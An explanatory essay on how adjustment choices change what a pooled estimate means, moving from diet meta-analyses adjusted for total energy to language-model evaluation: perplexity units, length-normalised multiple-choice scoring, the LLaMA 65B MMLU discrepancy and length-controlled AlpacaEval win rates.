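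The groups need to be alike in other respects. Deeks and colleagues give the example of bone marrow transplants for leukaemia, where a subgroup analysis might find that the age of a sibling donor predicts success. The recipient's age probably explains this, because siblings tend to be of similar ages. Similarly, researchers studying diet can adjust for total energy only if their questionnaire covers the whole diet, so the studies that adjust may also have measured the food of interest more carefully.

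A paper that reports both estimates for the same people avoids this problem, because only the adjustment differs. However, the reviewer can't use the standard subgroup test to compare them, because it assumes that the groups contain different people.

*Meta-regression* extends the subgroup comparison to several study characteristics at once. Each study is one data point, and precise studies count for more:

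result = c₀ + c₁ × (1 if the study adjusted for total energy, 0 if not) + c₂ × (another characteristic) + variation between studies + error

The coefficient c₁ estimates how much the adjustment changes the result. Deeks and colleagues advise against meta-regression with fewer than ten studies, and suggest at least ten for each characteristic. Even ten is too few if nearly all the studies made the adjustment or nearly all did not, as happened for saturated fat in the dietary audit.

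Meta-regression also assumes that adjustment changes the result by the same amount everywhere. Becker and Wu describe a review of the effect of schooling on earnings in which studies that controlled for ability tended to find larger effects in the United States and smaller ones elsewhere. A single c₁ would have averaged an increase with a decrease. It also matters how the reviewer codes the adjustment. One review across psychology, sociology, marketing and management found that the number of extra variables in a regression made no difference to the results. Becker and Wu suspect that combining so many fields diluted any effect, but the number of variables is also a poor guide to which ones were included.

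The reviewer also cannot make up for a missing adjustment by entering each study's average energy intake as a characteristic. Deeks and colleagues explain that a relationship between study averages can differ from the relationship among people within each study, and can even run in the opposite direction.

### Odds ratios can change without confounding

Comparisons between adjusted and unadjusted results have a further complication when the result is an odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. Imagine a randomised trial of a drug in 400 patients, half with a severe form of the disease and half with a mild form:

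| Patients | Recovered without the drug | Recovered with the drug | Odds ratio | Difference in risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe | 20 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 4.0 | 30 points |
| Mild | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 4.0 | 30 points |
| All | 70 of 200 | 130 of 200 | 3.4 | 30 points |

Severity is not a confounder, because both arms have the same mix of patients. Yet the odds ratio is 4.0 among severe patients, 4.0 among mild ones and 3.4 overall. Statisticians call this *non-collapsibility*. It happens because odds are not proportional to probabilities, so averaging the probabilities and then calculating the odds ratio gives a different answer from calculating it within each group. The difference in risk does not have this property and is 30 points in both groups and overall.

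Both odds ratios are correct. The 4.0 compares patients of the same severity, and the 3.4 compares the whole treated group with the whole untreated group. So two teams could run this trial perfectly and report different odds ratios because only one adjusted for severity. A reviewer might wrongly conclude from the difference that severity was a confounder, and a meta-regression would show the difference as an effect of adjustment. The gap is small when the outcome is rare. Hazard ratios behave similarly. Reviews of observational studies are especially likely to have this problem because, as Cochrane points out, the odds ratio is the only such measure that case-control studies can estimate, and studies often adjust with logistic regression, which also produces odds ratios.

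### Translating one estimate into another

If a paper reports enough coefficients, the reviewer can convert its result to the estimand the review needs. Suppose a study estimates that 100 kcal of sugars raises glucose by 5.0 (standard error 0.5) and that 100 kcal of other food raises it by 3.0 (standard error 0.3). The substitution effect is 5.0 − 3.0 = 2.0. If another paper reports 2.0 for sugars with total energy held fixed and 3.0 for total energy, the reviewer can add the two to get the addition effect, 5.0.

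The standard error of the result again depends on a covariance that few papers report. When it is missing, Becker and Wu suggest assuming either that the coefficients are uncorrelated or that they have a modest correlation, such as 0.2. In the example, these assumptions give standard errors of 0.58 and 0.53, respectively.

For diets, both standard errors are probably too small. Becker and Wu note that in a regression with two variables, the correlation between the coefficients is the negative of the correlation between the variables. People who eat more sugar tend to eat more of everything, so the coefficients will be negatively correlated. If the intakes correlate at 0.5, the coefficients correlate at −0.5 and the true standard error is 0.70. A reviewer who assumed a correlation of 0.2 would give this study 75% too much weight.

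Subtracting coefficients also cannot restore detail that the original model left out. In the second sugar simulation by Tomova and colleagues, the true effect of sugars in place of everything else was 1.75. Subtracting the coefficient for remaining energy from the one for sugars gave 2.05, the same as the model with total energy, because both models treat all other food as a single quantity.

In Becker and Wu's own method, the reviewer collects every coefficient from every study, together with the covariances, and pools them jointly by generalised least squares, which allows for correlation between coefficients from the same study. A study that left out a variable contributes fewer coefficients, but the omission can also change what the remaining coefficients mean.

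To allow for this, Becker and Wu add a term for the change. In their example, two studies estimate how teachers' verbal ability affects pupils' achievement, and only Study 1 adjusts for the pupils' earlier achievement. The expected coefficient is β₁ in Study 2 and β₁ + γ₁ in Study 1, where γ₁ is the effect of the extra adjustment. With only two studies, though, γ₁ would also include the effect of every other difference between them.

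Kundu, Tang and Chatterjee (2017), in *Generalized Meta-Analysis for Multiple Regression Models Across Studies with Disparate Covariate Information*, use extra data to work out how leaving out a variable changed each coefficient. Suppose one study relates an outcome to nutrient 1 alone and finds a slope of 0.40, while another relates it to nutrient 2 alone and finds 0.35 (with every variable rescaled to a standard deviation of 1). Neither team measured both nutrients. If the two intakes correlate at 0.5, each slope includes half of the other nutrient's effect:

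0.40 = β₁ + 0.5β₂

0.35 = β₂ + 0.5β₁

The solution is β₁ = 0.30 and β₂ = 0.20, the coefficients that a study including both nutrients would have produced. The correlation of 0.5 comes from a *reference sample*, a group of people whose intakes of both nutrients are known. The sample doesn't need data on who falls ill. Geneticists already use this approach widely to combine results for different genetic markers.

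The general method works on the same principle and also handles logistic regression, where non-collapsibility rules out such simple equations. Each published coefficient gives an equation, and the software finds the full model that comes closest to satisfying all of them. The method assumes that the studies sampled populations with the same distribution of variables and outcomes, that the full model is correct, and that the reference sample represents those populations. Every variable in the full model must also appear in at least one study. For diets, the full model might contain sugars and remaining energy, and a national dietary survey could supply the reference sample.

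In one of Kundu and colleagues' simulations, a study of 500 people measured three risk factors and a study of 5,000 measured only two. The true coefficient for the first factor was 0.26. An ordinary meta-analysis of the two-factor models gave 0.42 with a standard deviation of only 0.04, because that coefficient included some of the missing factor's effect. The small study alone gave 0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The new method gave 0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.09, so the large study added useful information even though it had not measured all three factors.

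The reference sample does not need to be large. In another simulation, precision stopped improving at about 100 people. But the sample does need to resemble the study populations. If the nutrients in the example correlated at 0.2 in the reference sample rather than at 0.5, the answers would be 0.34 and 0.28 instead of 0.30 and 0.20. When Kundu and colleagues used a reference sample with stronger correlations than the study populations had, one coefficient was 0.09 too low. They call the biases in such cases small, though this one is about a third of the true value. They also provide a test for violated assumptions, which works only if the studies have some variables in common.

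In the method's application to breast cancer, eight cohorts had recorded family history, weight, age at first period and age at first birth. A ninth, smaller study had also recorded previous biopsies and the density of the breast tissue on a mammogram. Ordinary pooling without density gave an odds ratio of about 1.15 for the heaviest group of women compared with the lightest. The new method, which included density in the model, gave about 1.9. Heavier women tend to have less dense breasts, and dense tissue is a strong risk factor, so omitting density hides much of the association with weight.

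The right odds ratio depends on the reviewer's question. If gaining weight itself reduces density, then density is a mediator, and 1.9 leaves out a protective part of weight's effect. The method can translate results into a fuller model, but the reviewer still has to judge whether that model has the right estimand. Kundu and colleagues advise caution about causal interpretation and consider the method more suitable for predicting risk.

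### Reanalysing the original data

With individual participant data, the reviewer can choose the estimand and fit the same model to every study, as Ortega and colleagues recommend. The reviewer obtains each data set, converts the variables to common units, runs the same prespecified regression on each and pools the results. The reviewer can also calculate risk differences instead of odds ratios, which removes the problem of non-collapsibility.

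Reanalysis works only if every study measured what the model needs. Of the 81 fish models in the dietary audit, 19 recorded intake only as a frequency, such as "often" or "never", which nobody can convert reliably into calories. Raw data can also be hard to get. Becker and Wu call it quite unusual for a reviewer to have them, and Kundu and colleagues mention logistical, ethical and privacy concerns. Studies whose teams agree to share their data may also differ from the rest.

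A reviewer can sometimes get the main benefit of reanalysis, a common model, without the raw data. Becker and Wu show that if all the studies fit the same linear model and report its covariances and error variance, a reviewer can combine these summaries to get exactly the estimate the raw data would give. Teams that cannot release their records could therefore agree on a regression, run it themselves and publish the full output.

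### The dispute over random effects

Many reviewers instead use a random-effects model, which allows for differences between studies without explaining them. They have a reasonable case, since no two studies are identical. Deeks and colleagues respond to the complaint that meta-analysis mixes apples and oranges by saying this is fine if the question is about fruit. For example, a reviewer can average trials of different drugs to learn about the drug class as a whole. Cochrane's chapter on non-randomised studies makes random effects the default because such studies are expected to vary. The variation may also be harmless. Becker and Wu say it is unclear how often differences between regression models change the coefficients in important ways, and that adding a variable unrelated to the exposure may hardly matter.

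The case against pooling is that an average of answers to different questions may not answer any of them. Ortega and colleagues call such pooled estimates ill-defined. Deeks and colleagues do not favour either fixed or random effects in general, but they say that random effects are mainly for heterogeneity that cannot be explained and are no substitute for investigating it. Differences in adjustment strategy are one explanation, and the reviewer can find them in the papers' methods sections.

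With the mixed estimands in the twenty-study example, the random-effects estimate is typically still 3.5. Its confidence interval widens only slightly, to between 2.2 and 4.8, and still excludes both true effects, 2.0 and 5.0. Deeks and colleagues recommend also reporting a *prediction interval*, the range in which the effect in a new, similar study would probably fall. Here it runs from about 0 to 7, which includes both true effects, but the model assumes that effects cluster around 3.5, where there are none.

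The fruit argument works when the average answers a broader question that someone has, but it is hard to think of anyone who needs the average effect of adding sugar and substituting it for other sources of energy. Becker and Wu's reassurance does not apply either, because total energy includes the energy from sugar and so is almost always related to it. Random effects are a sensible way to handle the variation that remains among studies with similar estimands, but a poor way to handle a known difference between addition and substitution.

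Reviewers can also choose not to average the results. Cochrane expects this to be the norm in reviews that include non-randomised studies, and recommends plotting each result with its confidence interval and leaving out the pooled estimate. A review of circumcision and HIV infection did this, grouping cohort, cross-sectional and case-control studies separately. Tests for heterogeneity and meta-regression are still worthwhile in such a review because they can help explain why the results differ.

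## Language-model loss divided by tokens, words or bytes

Researchers calculate *perplexity*, the standard measure of how well a language model predicts text, per token, per word or per byte, often without saying which. Converting between these versions can take only two counts, the text's length in each unit, whereas converting a diet study's result from one estimand to another usually takes unpublished covariances or raw data.

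### One loss, three perplexities

A language model works through a text from the beginning and, at each step, gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss at that step is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If L is the sum of these losses over the whole text, then

perplexity = exp(L / N)

where N is the length of the text. A perplexity of 8 per token means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. But N can also count words, which software usually finds by splitting the text at spaces, or bytes, the units in which computers store text (an unaccented English letter takes one). Suppose a model has a total loss of 600 on a short text:

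| Unit | Count | Loss per unit | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens | 300 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| Words | 240 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Bytes | 1,200 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

The three perplexities describe the same predictions. Because L is the same in each row, the logarithms of any two perplexities are in the inverse ratio of their counts:

ln(perplexity per word) / ln(perplexity per token) = tokens / words

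Here 2.5 / 2.0 = 300 / 240 = 1.25. *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) bases its conversion on the same principle, that a test text contains the same amount of information no matter how one splits it.

The length of a text is constant once the text and the unit are fixed, so anyone who knows the length can multiply by it to recover the total loss. Dividing by a total caused more trouble in the nutrient density model because total energy intake varies from person to person.

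A reviewer can't avoid the conversion by using each paper's percentage change in perplexity. If compressing the model raises its total loss from 600 to 630, its perplexity rises by 10.5% per token but by 13.3% per word. The ratio of the log perplexities is 1.05 in both cases, because N, the number of tokens or words, cancels.

### Checking a published pair

Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, which describes a shared repository of evaluation results, give an example from research on compression. Researchers in that field often use perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to measure how much a compressed model has lost. The script released with GPTQ, a compression method, divides by tokens. The LM Evaluation Harness, widely used software from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, divides by words or bytes. Batzner and colleagues list both kinds of result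 for two of Meta's models, and the formula above gives the number of tokens per word that each pair implies:

| Model | Perplexity per token | Perplexity per word | Implied tokens per word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.4687 | 8.7939 | 2.174 / 1.699 = 1.28 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.8605 | 12.2907 | 2.509 / 2.385 = 1.05 |

A reader who overlooked the units could mistakenly conclude that a badly compressed Llama-2-7B, with a perplexity of 6.5 per token, is better than the original, with 8.8 per word.

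Batzner and colleagues state that the summed loss is identical in both columns. If so, 1.28 and 1.05 should match the real token counts, but they probably don't. WikiText's test set has about 246,000 words by the dataset's own count, according to *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026). Taylor and McCoy report in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* that the Mixtral models, made by Mistral, divide the text into 328,704 tokens. Lotz, Lopes and colleagues (2025) list Mistral and Llama 2 in *Beyond Text Compression* as using the same tokeniser (the component that cuts text into tokens), so Llama 2 should need about 1.34 tokens per word.

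The mismatch is probably larger for OPT. Llama 3's tokeniser splits the text into 288,768 tokens, or 1.17 per word. OPT's vocabulary is about half the size of Llama 3's, or smaller, and a smaller vocabulary usually splits text into more tokens, so a figure as low as 1.05 for OPT is hard to believe. With 1.34 and 1.17 tokens per word, the perplexities per word would be about 9.7 and 16 rather than 8.8 and 12.3.

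So the summed losses probably differ, as well as the denominators. Batzner and colleagues explain in an appendix that the two columns come from different software, which may not have given the models quite the same text. WikiText has spaces around its punctuation and writes some hyphens as "@-@". The harness cleans this up before the model reads the text, but counts the words in the original. GPTQ-style scripts generally leave the text as it is. Cleaned text has fewer tokens and looks more like ordinary writing, so its total loss should be lower. That would make the implied counts too small, as they seem to be.

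The runs may also differ in how much earlier text the models could see. Software usually splits a long text into windows, and a model predicts the start of each window badly because it sees little earlier text there. In Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, one model has a perplexity of 19.44 on WikiText-2 with separate windows and 16.44 with windows that overlap by half. The loss per token falls by about 6%, although the denominator is the same. *Rethinking Perplexity* (2026) reports that lengthening the window from 16 to 1,024 tokens cut perplexity by 57% to 62% across several models.

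This check is much more precise than Q or I², because the expected ratio is known and a single pair of results is enough. If the implied ratio matches the real token count, the reviewer can be fairly confident about converting other results from the same two programs. If it doesn't, the reviewer should find out what else differs besides the denominator before converting anything.

### Models with different tokenisers

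Suppose two models have the same total loss of 600 nats on a text, but one model's tokeniser splits the text into 300 tokens and the other's into 400. Their perplexities per token are 7.4 and 4.5. The models predict the text equally well, but the second seems much better because its loss is divided by more tokens.

Differences in tokenisation can change real rankings. Taylor and McCoy measured 18 models on WikiText-2 and converted every result to Llama 3's token count. Mixtral 8x7B had a lower perplexity per token than Gemma 3 27B (4.10 against 4.74), but after conversion Gemma's was lower (4.90 against 4.99). Similarly, Qwen 2.5 1.5B was ahead of Llama 3.2 1B before conversion (9.80 against 10.20) and behind it afterwards (10.63 against 10.20). These are close results on a single text, and many larger gaps survived the conversion, but a reviewer who pooled the per-token figures would favour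 models that split text into more tokens.

The usual remedy is *bits per byte*:

bits per byte = L / (B × ln 2)

*Byte Language Models* (2026) gives this formula, in which B is the number of bytes in the text and dividing by ln 2 converts the loss to bits. In the example, both models score 600 / (1,200 × 0.693) = 0.72 bits per byte. The byte count does not depend on the tokeniser, and bytes also work for languages such as Chinese that do not put spaces between words. Marin's *Perplexity Gap Analysis* describes software that assigns the loss on each token to the bytes it covers, so that researchers can compare two models on particular parts of a text. Results from different texts are still not comparable. Computer code and novels are not equally predictable, so an average of bits per byte from one study of each would depend on the choice of texts.

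*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), a paper on the LM Evaluation Harness, presents bits per byte as independent of the tokeniser. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, disagree. They consider untrained models, which give every token about the same probability. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, each token then has a loss of log₂(200,000) = 17.6 bits, whatever the text. They compare two tokenisers of that size, one of which needs fewer tokens because its tokens can span several words. The untrained models therefore differ by 0.88 bits per byte.

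Whether this is a flaw depends on the estimand. The tokeniser's contribution belongs in a comparison of how well complete systems predict a text, but not in a comparison of how much their networks learned from training, and bits per byte cannot separate it from the network's contribution. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no measure can have all the properties one would want here, and conclude that choosing a measure means choosing a research question.

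Bits per byte is also a poor substitute for a test score. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined models trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenisers, and compared each model's bits per byte on the text of four benchmarks with its scores on those benchmarks. The strongest correlation, on a set of maths problems, was −0.30, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. Part of the reason is that a model can lower its loss by getting better at predicting that a reply will be one of the listed options, without getting better at choosing between them.

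### Dividing by length in multiple-choice tests

Evaluators often score multiple-choice questions by calculating the probability of each option as a continuation of the question and taking the most probable as the model's answer. This puts long options at a disadvantage, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. To compensate, some evaluators divide the logarithm of each option's probability by the option's length. The LM Evaluation Harness can report accuracy with and without this adjustment, and it measures length in characters.

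Take two questions with invented log-probabilities:

| Question | Option | Log-probability | Characters | Per character |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What do honeybees turn into honey? | nectar (correct) | −6.0 | 6 | −1.0 |
| | small pieces of leaf | −10.0 | 20 | −0.5 |
| Why does ice float on water? | it is less dense than water (correct) | −13.5 | 27 | −0.5 |
| | it is dry | −9.0 | 9 | −1.0 |

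The option with the highest score is taken as the model's answer. Under plain scoring, the model answers "nectar", which is right, and "it is dry", which is wrong. Under per-character scoring, it chooses the leaf, which is wrong, and the correct explanation of ice. Accuracy is 50% under both rules, but the model's answer to each question differs.

Now suppose a paper reports a plain accuracy of 50% on 100 two-option questions. If half of them are like the honey question and the model gets the rest wrong under either rule, its accuracy per character is zero. If half are like the ice question and it gets the rest right under either rule, its accuracy per character is 100%. In general,

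accuracy per character = plain accuracy − share that become wrong + share that become right

and the plain accuracy does not reveal either share. Knowing the average length of the options would not help, because the outcome depends on how the probabilities and lengths combine within each question. Even item-level data are not enough if they record only whether each answer was right. The reviewer needs the log-probability and length of every option, and with those can recompute the score exactly.

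Perplexity is easy to convert because it depends only on the total loss and the number of tokens, words or bytes it is divided by. A multiple-choice score is harder to convert because the answer to each question is chosen using losses that have already been divided.

Papers sometimes mix the two rules. Lotz and colleagues, for instance, calculate a "reasoning" average from length-normalised accuracy on three benchmarks and plain accuracy on a fourth. The comparison between their own models is fair because every model gets the same mix. But a reviewer could not safely compare their averages, which are about 55% for the larger models, with those from a paper that used plain accuracy throughout.

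### LLaMA 65B's two scores on MMLU

The best-known dispute of this kind began in 2023, when users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA 65B scored far lower there than in Meta's own paper. The benchmark was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a test of four-option questions on 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs that run it. LLaMA 65B scored 63.6% with the code from MMLU's creators, 63.7% with Stanford's HELM and 48.8% with the LM Evaluation Harness, which the leaderboard used.

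The prompts differed slightly. For example, the harness left out the line that names the subject and put the word "Choices" before the options. The programs also took the model's answer in different ways:

- The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, and ignored everything else the model might have written.
- HELM had the model write its answer, and counted it as correct only if it was the right letter.
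- The harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, each consisting of the letter and the text after it, with the option of dividing by the number of tokens.

It is tempting to look for a correction factor, but the results for other models rule one out:

| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
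| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

LLaMA 65B scores 15 points lower on the harness than on HELM, while GPT-NeoX 20B scores 8 points higher. The switch also moves Falcon 40B ahead of LLaMA 65B. Across all eight models Hugging Face tested, scores fall by about 2.5 points on average, so a meta-regression with a single coefficient for the software would give a small correction that is badly wrong for most of the models. The pattern may arise because weaker models can often identify the most plausible answer from its wording but can't reliably match it to a letter. When answering with letters, GPT-NeoX 20B scored about 25%, which is what guessing would produce.

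Nobody seems to have worked out how much each difference contributed to the 15 points. Dividing by length may have contributed little or nothing. A participant in the leaderboard's discussion thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results* also blamed a tokenisation fault in the harness version the leaderboard was using, and wrote that a later version would raise LLaMA-based models' scores by around 5 points on average.

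The remedy was to analyse all the results in the same way, as Ortega and colleagues recommend for studies of diet. Contributors to the harness rewrote its MMLU test to match the original code, and Hugging Face ran all the models again. Stanford later set up a separate leaderboard that uses standardised prompts and publishes every raw prompt and prediction (Stanford CRFM, *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, 2024). Anyone can use published predictions to recompute a score based on answer letters. Recomputing the harness's old score would also require the probability of each full answer, which companies that offer their models only through an online service do not always disclose.

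## Win rates with and without adjustment for answer length

Open-ended requests such as "help me improve my handwriting" have no single correct answer, so evaluators often show two models' answers to a judge, either a person or another language model. They then report a *win rate*, the share of comparisons that a model wins. Both kinds of judge tend to prefer longer answers. Some evaluators adjust for this and others don't, so the same model can have two very different win rates.

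### How AlpacaEval scores a model

AlpacaEval, a benchmark from 2023, has 805 instructions chosen to represent what people typed into the online demo of an early chatbot. The tested model and a fixed *baseline*, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two answers in random order and outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

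AlpacaEval's original developers did not adjust for answer length because human annotators had shown a similar preference for long answers. This became a problem once AlpacaEval was a public leaderboard. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked the baseline model to answer "with as much detail as possible", and its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50.0% to 64.3%. When they asked it to be concise, the win rate fell to 22.9%.

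### The 2024 correction

To correct for length, Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the judge's probabilities:

log-odds that the model wins = model term + φ × tanh(d / s) + instruction term

The model term is a constant for each model. In the length term, d is the difference in length between the two answers and s is the standard deviation of such differences. Because tanh levels off near 1 and −1, an extra hundred words matter less when one answer is already much longer than the other. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the judge's preference varies with length, and each model has its own φ. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others.

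The second step is to set the length term to zero for every instruction, calculate the resulting win probabilities and average them. For example, suppose the model term is −0.4, φ is 1.0, the instruction term is zero and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The log-odds are −0.4 + 0.76 = 0.36, which is a 59% chance of winning. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.4, which is a 40% chance.

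The baseline still scores 50% after this correction, and if one model beats another 40% of the time, the second still beats the first 60% of the time. Galambosi and others had earlier proposed dividing the win rate by some function of length. That method generally loses these properties, but it performed almost as well in the tests by Dubois and colleagues.

A developer could game the regression by cutting nearly all of a model's answers down to a few characters and leaving intact only those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the adjusted one was 25.9%. They added a penalty on large values of φ, which lowered the adjusted rate to 12.2% and hardly changed the scores of models whose answers were unaltered.

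### Length as a mediator

Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, meaning that the model affects how long the answers are, and length affects the judge's preference. Their adjusted win rate estimates a *controlled direct effect*, the effect of changing the exposure (here, the model) while holding the mediator at a chosen value (here, no difference in length). The raw win rate estimates the total effect, including whatever the model gains or loses through length.

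Adjusting a win rate for answer length resembles adjusting a diet study for total energy, because both methods hold a total fixed and so change the estimand. In the diet study, this change follows from algebra alone because total energy includes the energy from the food under study. Answer length is not a sum that includes the exposure. How much the adjustment changes a win rate depends on how long the model's answers are and how the judge responds to their length.

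The reason for adjusting also differs. Diet researchers adjust partly to remove confounding by body size. In AlpacaEval, both models answer the same instructions, and length cannot confound the comparison because each model determines the length of its own answers. The raw win rate is therefore an unconfounded estimate of how much this judge prefers one model's answers to another's. But the judge's preference is only a proxy for quality, and it may depend on length more than quality does. An ideal correction would remove only that excess. Setting the length term to zero removes the whole contribution of length, including any real benefit of a fuller answer.

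### What the correction achieved

Dubois and colleagues gave six models the same two instructions about detail and concision, with these win rates:

| Model | Raw: concise / standard / detailed | Raw range | Adjusted: concise / standard / detailed | Adjusted range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 22.9 / 50.0 / 64.3 | 41.4 | 41.9 / 50.0 / 51.6 | 9.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 18.3 / 24.6 | 10.9 | 23.0 / 23.7 / 23.2 | 0.7 |
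| gpt4_0613 (an earlier GPT-4) | 9.4 / 15.8 / 23.2 | 13.8 | 21.6 / 30.2 / 33.8 | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 15.7 / 24.4 | 15.2 | 18.2 / 25.3 / 30.3 | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 / 9.2 / 12.8 | 5.4 | 15.8 / 19.3 / 22.0 | 6.2 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 / 2.6 / 2.9 | 0.9 | 4.5 / 5.9 / 6.8 | 2.3 |

On the raw scale, Claude 2.1 scores higher when asked for detail (24.4) than the much stronger baseline does when asked for concision (22.9). The adjustment cuts the baseline's range across prompts from 41 points to 10 and almost eliminates Mixtral's. It has much less effect on the other models. The earlier GPT-4's range only falls from 13.8 points to 12.2, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rises slightly, although its adjusted scores are higher and so vary less in relative terms. Dubois and colleagues measure variation across prompts as the standard deviation relative to the score, which falls from 25% to 10%. An adjustment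 should not necessarily remove all of this variation, since a request for detail can make an answer more useful as well as longer.

The adjusted scores also agree better with Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07 for the improvement). Arena's voters also like long answers, and Dubois and colleagues used Arena scores that were not adjusted for length. The improvement therefore suggests that the AI judge had favoured length more than people do. It doesn't show that people are wrong to prefer longer answers, or that an adjustment should remove the effect of length entirely. Agreement with voters is also limited evidence of quality. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that AI judges' preferences do not correlate with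 more concrete measures of how well a model is aligned.

### Mixing the two scales

Raw and adjusted win rates are both percentages against the same baseline on the same 805 instructions, so they are easy to confuse. Dubois and colleagues list both for a leaderboard from March 2024:

| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Adjusted win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 |
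| gpt4_0613 | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 |

Opus leads by 13.2 points on the raw scale and by 10.2 on the adjusted one. But a reader who compared Opus's raw score from one paper (29.0) with the other model's adjusted score from another (30.2) would conclude that Opus was slightly worse. Comparing Opus's adjusted score with the other model's raw score would give Opus a lead of 24.6 points. Readers cannot tell which scale a paper used from the baseline's score, because it is 50.0 on both.

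A reviewer can't convert one scale to the other from the average length either. Three models on that leaderboard wrote answers averaging between 1,362 and 1,365 characters, but the adjustment raised GPT-4 from 23.6 to 38.1 and Mistral Large from 21.4 to 32.7, and left a much weaker model, Guanaco 7B, at 2.9. The calculation requires the length of each answer and the judge's verdict on it. With such item-level data it takes little computation, and Dubois and colleagues applied it to more than 120 models already on the leaderboard without collecting new answers.

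Meta-analyses usually pool effects rather than scores, and one might hope that the choice of scale would cancel out when both models in a comparison use the same one. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), from researchers at Meta and New York University, provides a test. It compares two ways of training a model on pairs of better and worse answers. One is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method, and the other, LIFT-DPO, adds examples that state a length limit. The effects of switching from DPO to LIFT-DPO, calculated from the published win rates, are:

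| Starting model | Change in average length (words) | Effect on raw win rate | Effect on adjusted win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 70B | +9 | +1.3 | +2.3 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | +24 | +0.3 | −2.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | −30 | −0.6 | +1.8 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | −23 | −3.1 | +0.2 |

Adjusting for answer length changes the sign of LIFT-DPO's effect on win rate for three of the four models. On average, LIFT-DPO lowers the raw win rate by 0.5 points and raises the adjusted one by 0.4. If the four results came from separate papers that each reported only one scale, their simple average could be anywhere from −1.3 to +1.15, depending on which scale each paper used. With 805 instructions, differences of a point or two may well be due to chance, so these results are poor evidence about LIFT-DPO, but they do show that comparing models within a paper does not remove the problem of differing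 scales.

### Models that never give short answers

To estimate how a model would do at the baseline's length, the regression needs some of the model's answers to be about that length. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, point out that AlpacaEval does not check this. The requirement is an instance of *positivity*, the causal-inference assumption that the data include every combination of exposure and covariate that the analysis compares. If a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, its score at equal length is an extrapolation.

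With this formula, the adjusted score of a very long-winded model will tend to be too high. If every answer is between two and four standard deviations longer than the baseline's, the value of tanh is between 0.96 and 1.00. The length term is then almost constant, so the regression cannot distinguish it from the model term. A model term of −0.5 with φ = 1.0 fits the data about as well as a model term of 0.5 with φ = 0. Both imply a raw win rate of about 62%, but the adjusted win rate is 38% in the first case and 62% in the second. The penalty on large φ, which protects against truncated answers, favours the second.

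D'Oosterlinck and colleagues may have found an example. They trained a version of Llama 3 8B whose answers were on average 1,883 characters longer than the original's. They thought its adjusted win rate seemed disproportionately high given its gain of 2.5 points on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark whose questions have known answers. Their best method gained 7.7 points on the same benchmark. They suggest that a failure of positivity might explain the high win rate, but they did not test this.

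This is the nutrition checklist's question about whether the people in a study could make the change being studied. If the answer is no, an evaluator can do more about it than a nutritionist can, because it is easy to ask a model for both short and long replies. However, a model asked to be brief may reply differently from how it would if it were naturally brief.

### When length is part of the answer

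Even where the regression has enough data, developers can influence the adjusted score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reports that the adjusted win rate of one model, a Llama 3 8B trained with LIFT-DPO, varied from 23% to 29% depending on the length limit in its instructions. At the best limit, it scored about as well as Mistral Medium, a considerably stronger model.

The researchers argue that the expected length of an answer is often ill-defined. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on whether the person is using a phone or writing a report. They propose capping length instead of adjusting for it, by putting a word limit in the request. An answer that exceeds the limit loses automatically, and the judge compares the rest as usual.

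Win rates under a word limit also depend on whether models obey it. GPT-4 Turbo's April 2024 version led Llama 3 70B by 55.0 to 34.4 on the length-adjusted scale but trailed it by 29.2 to 38.5 with word limits, largely because it broke the limit in 49% of its answers, compared with 10% for Llama. The same instructions therefore have a third set of win rates, which ranks the models differently.

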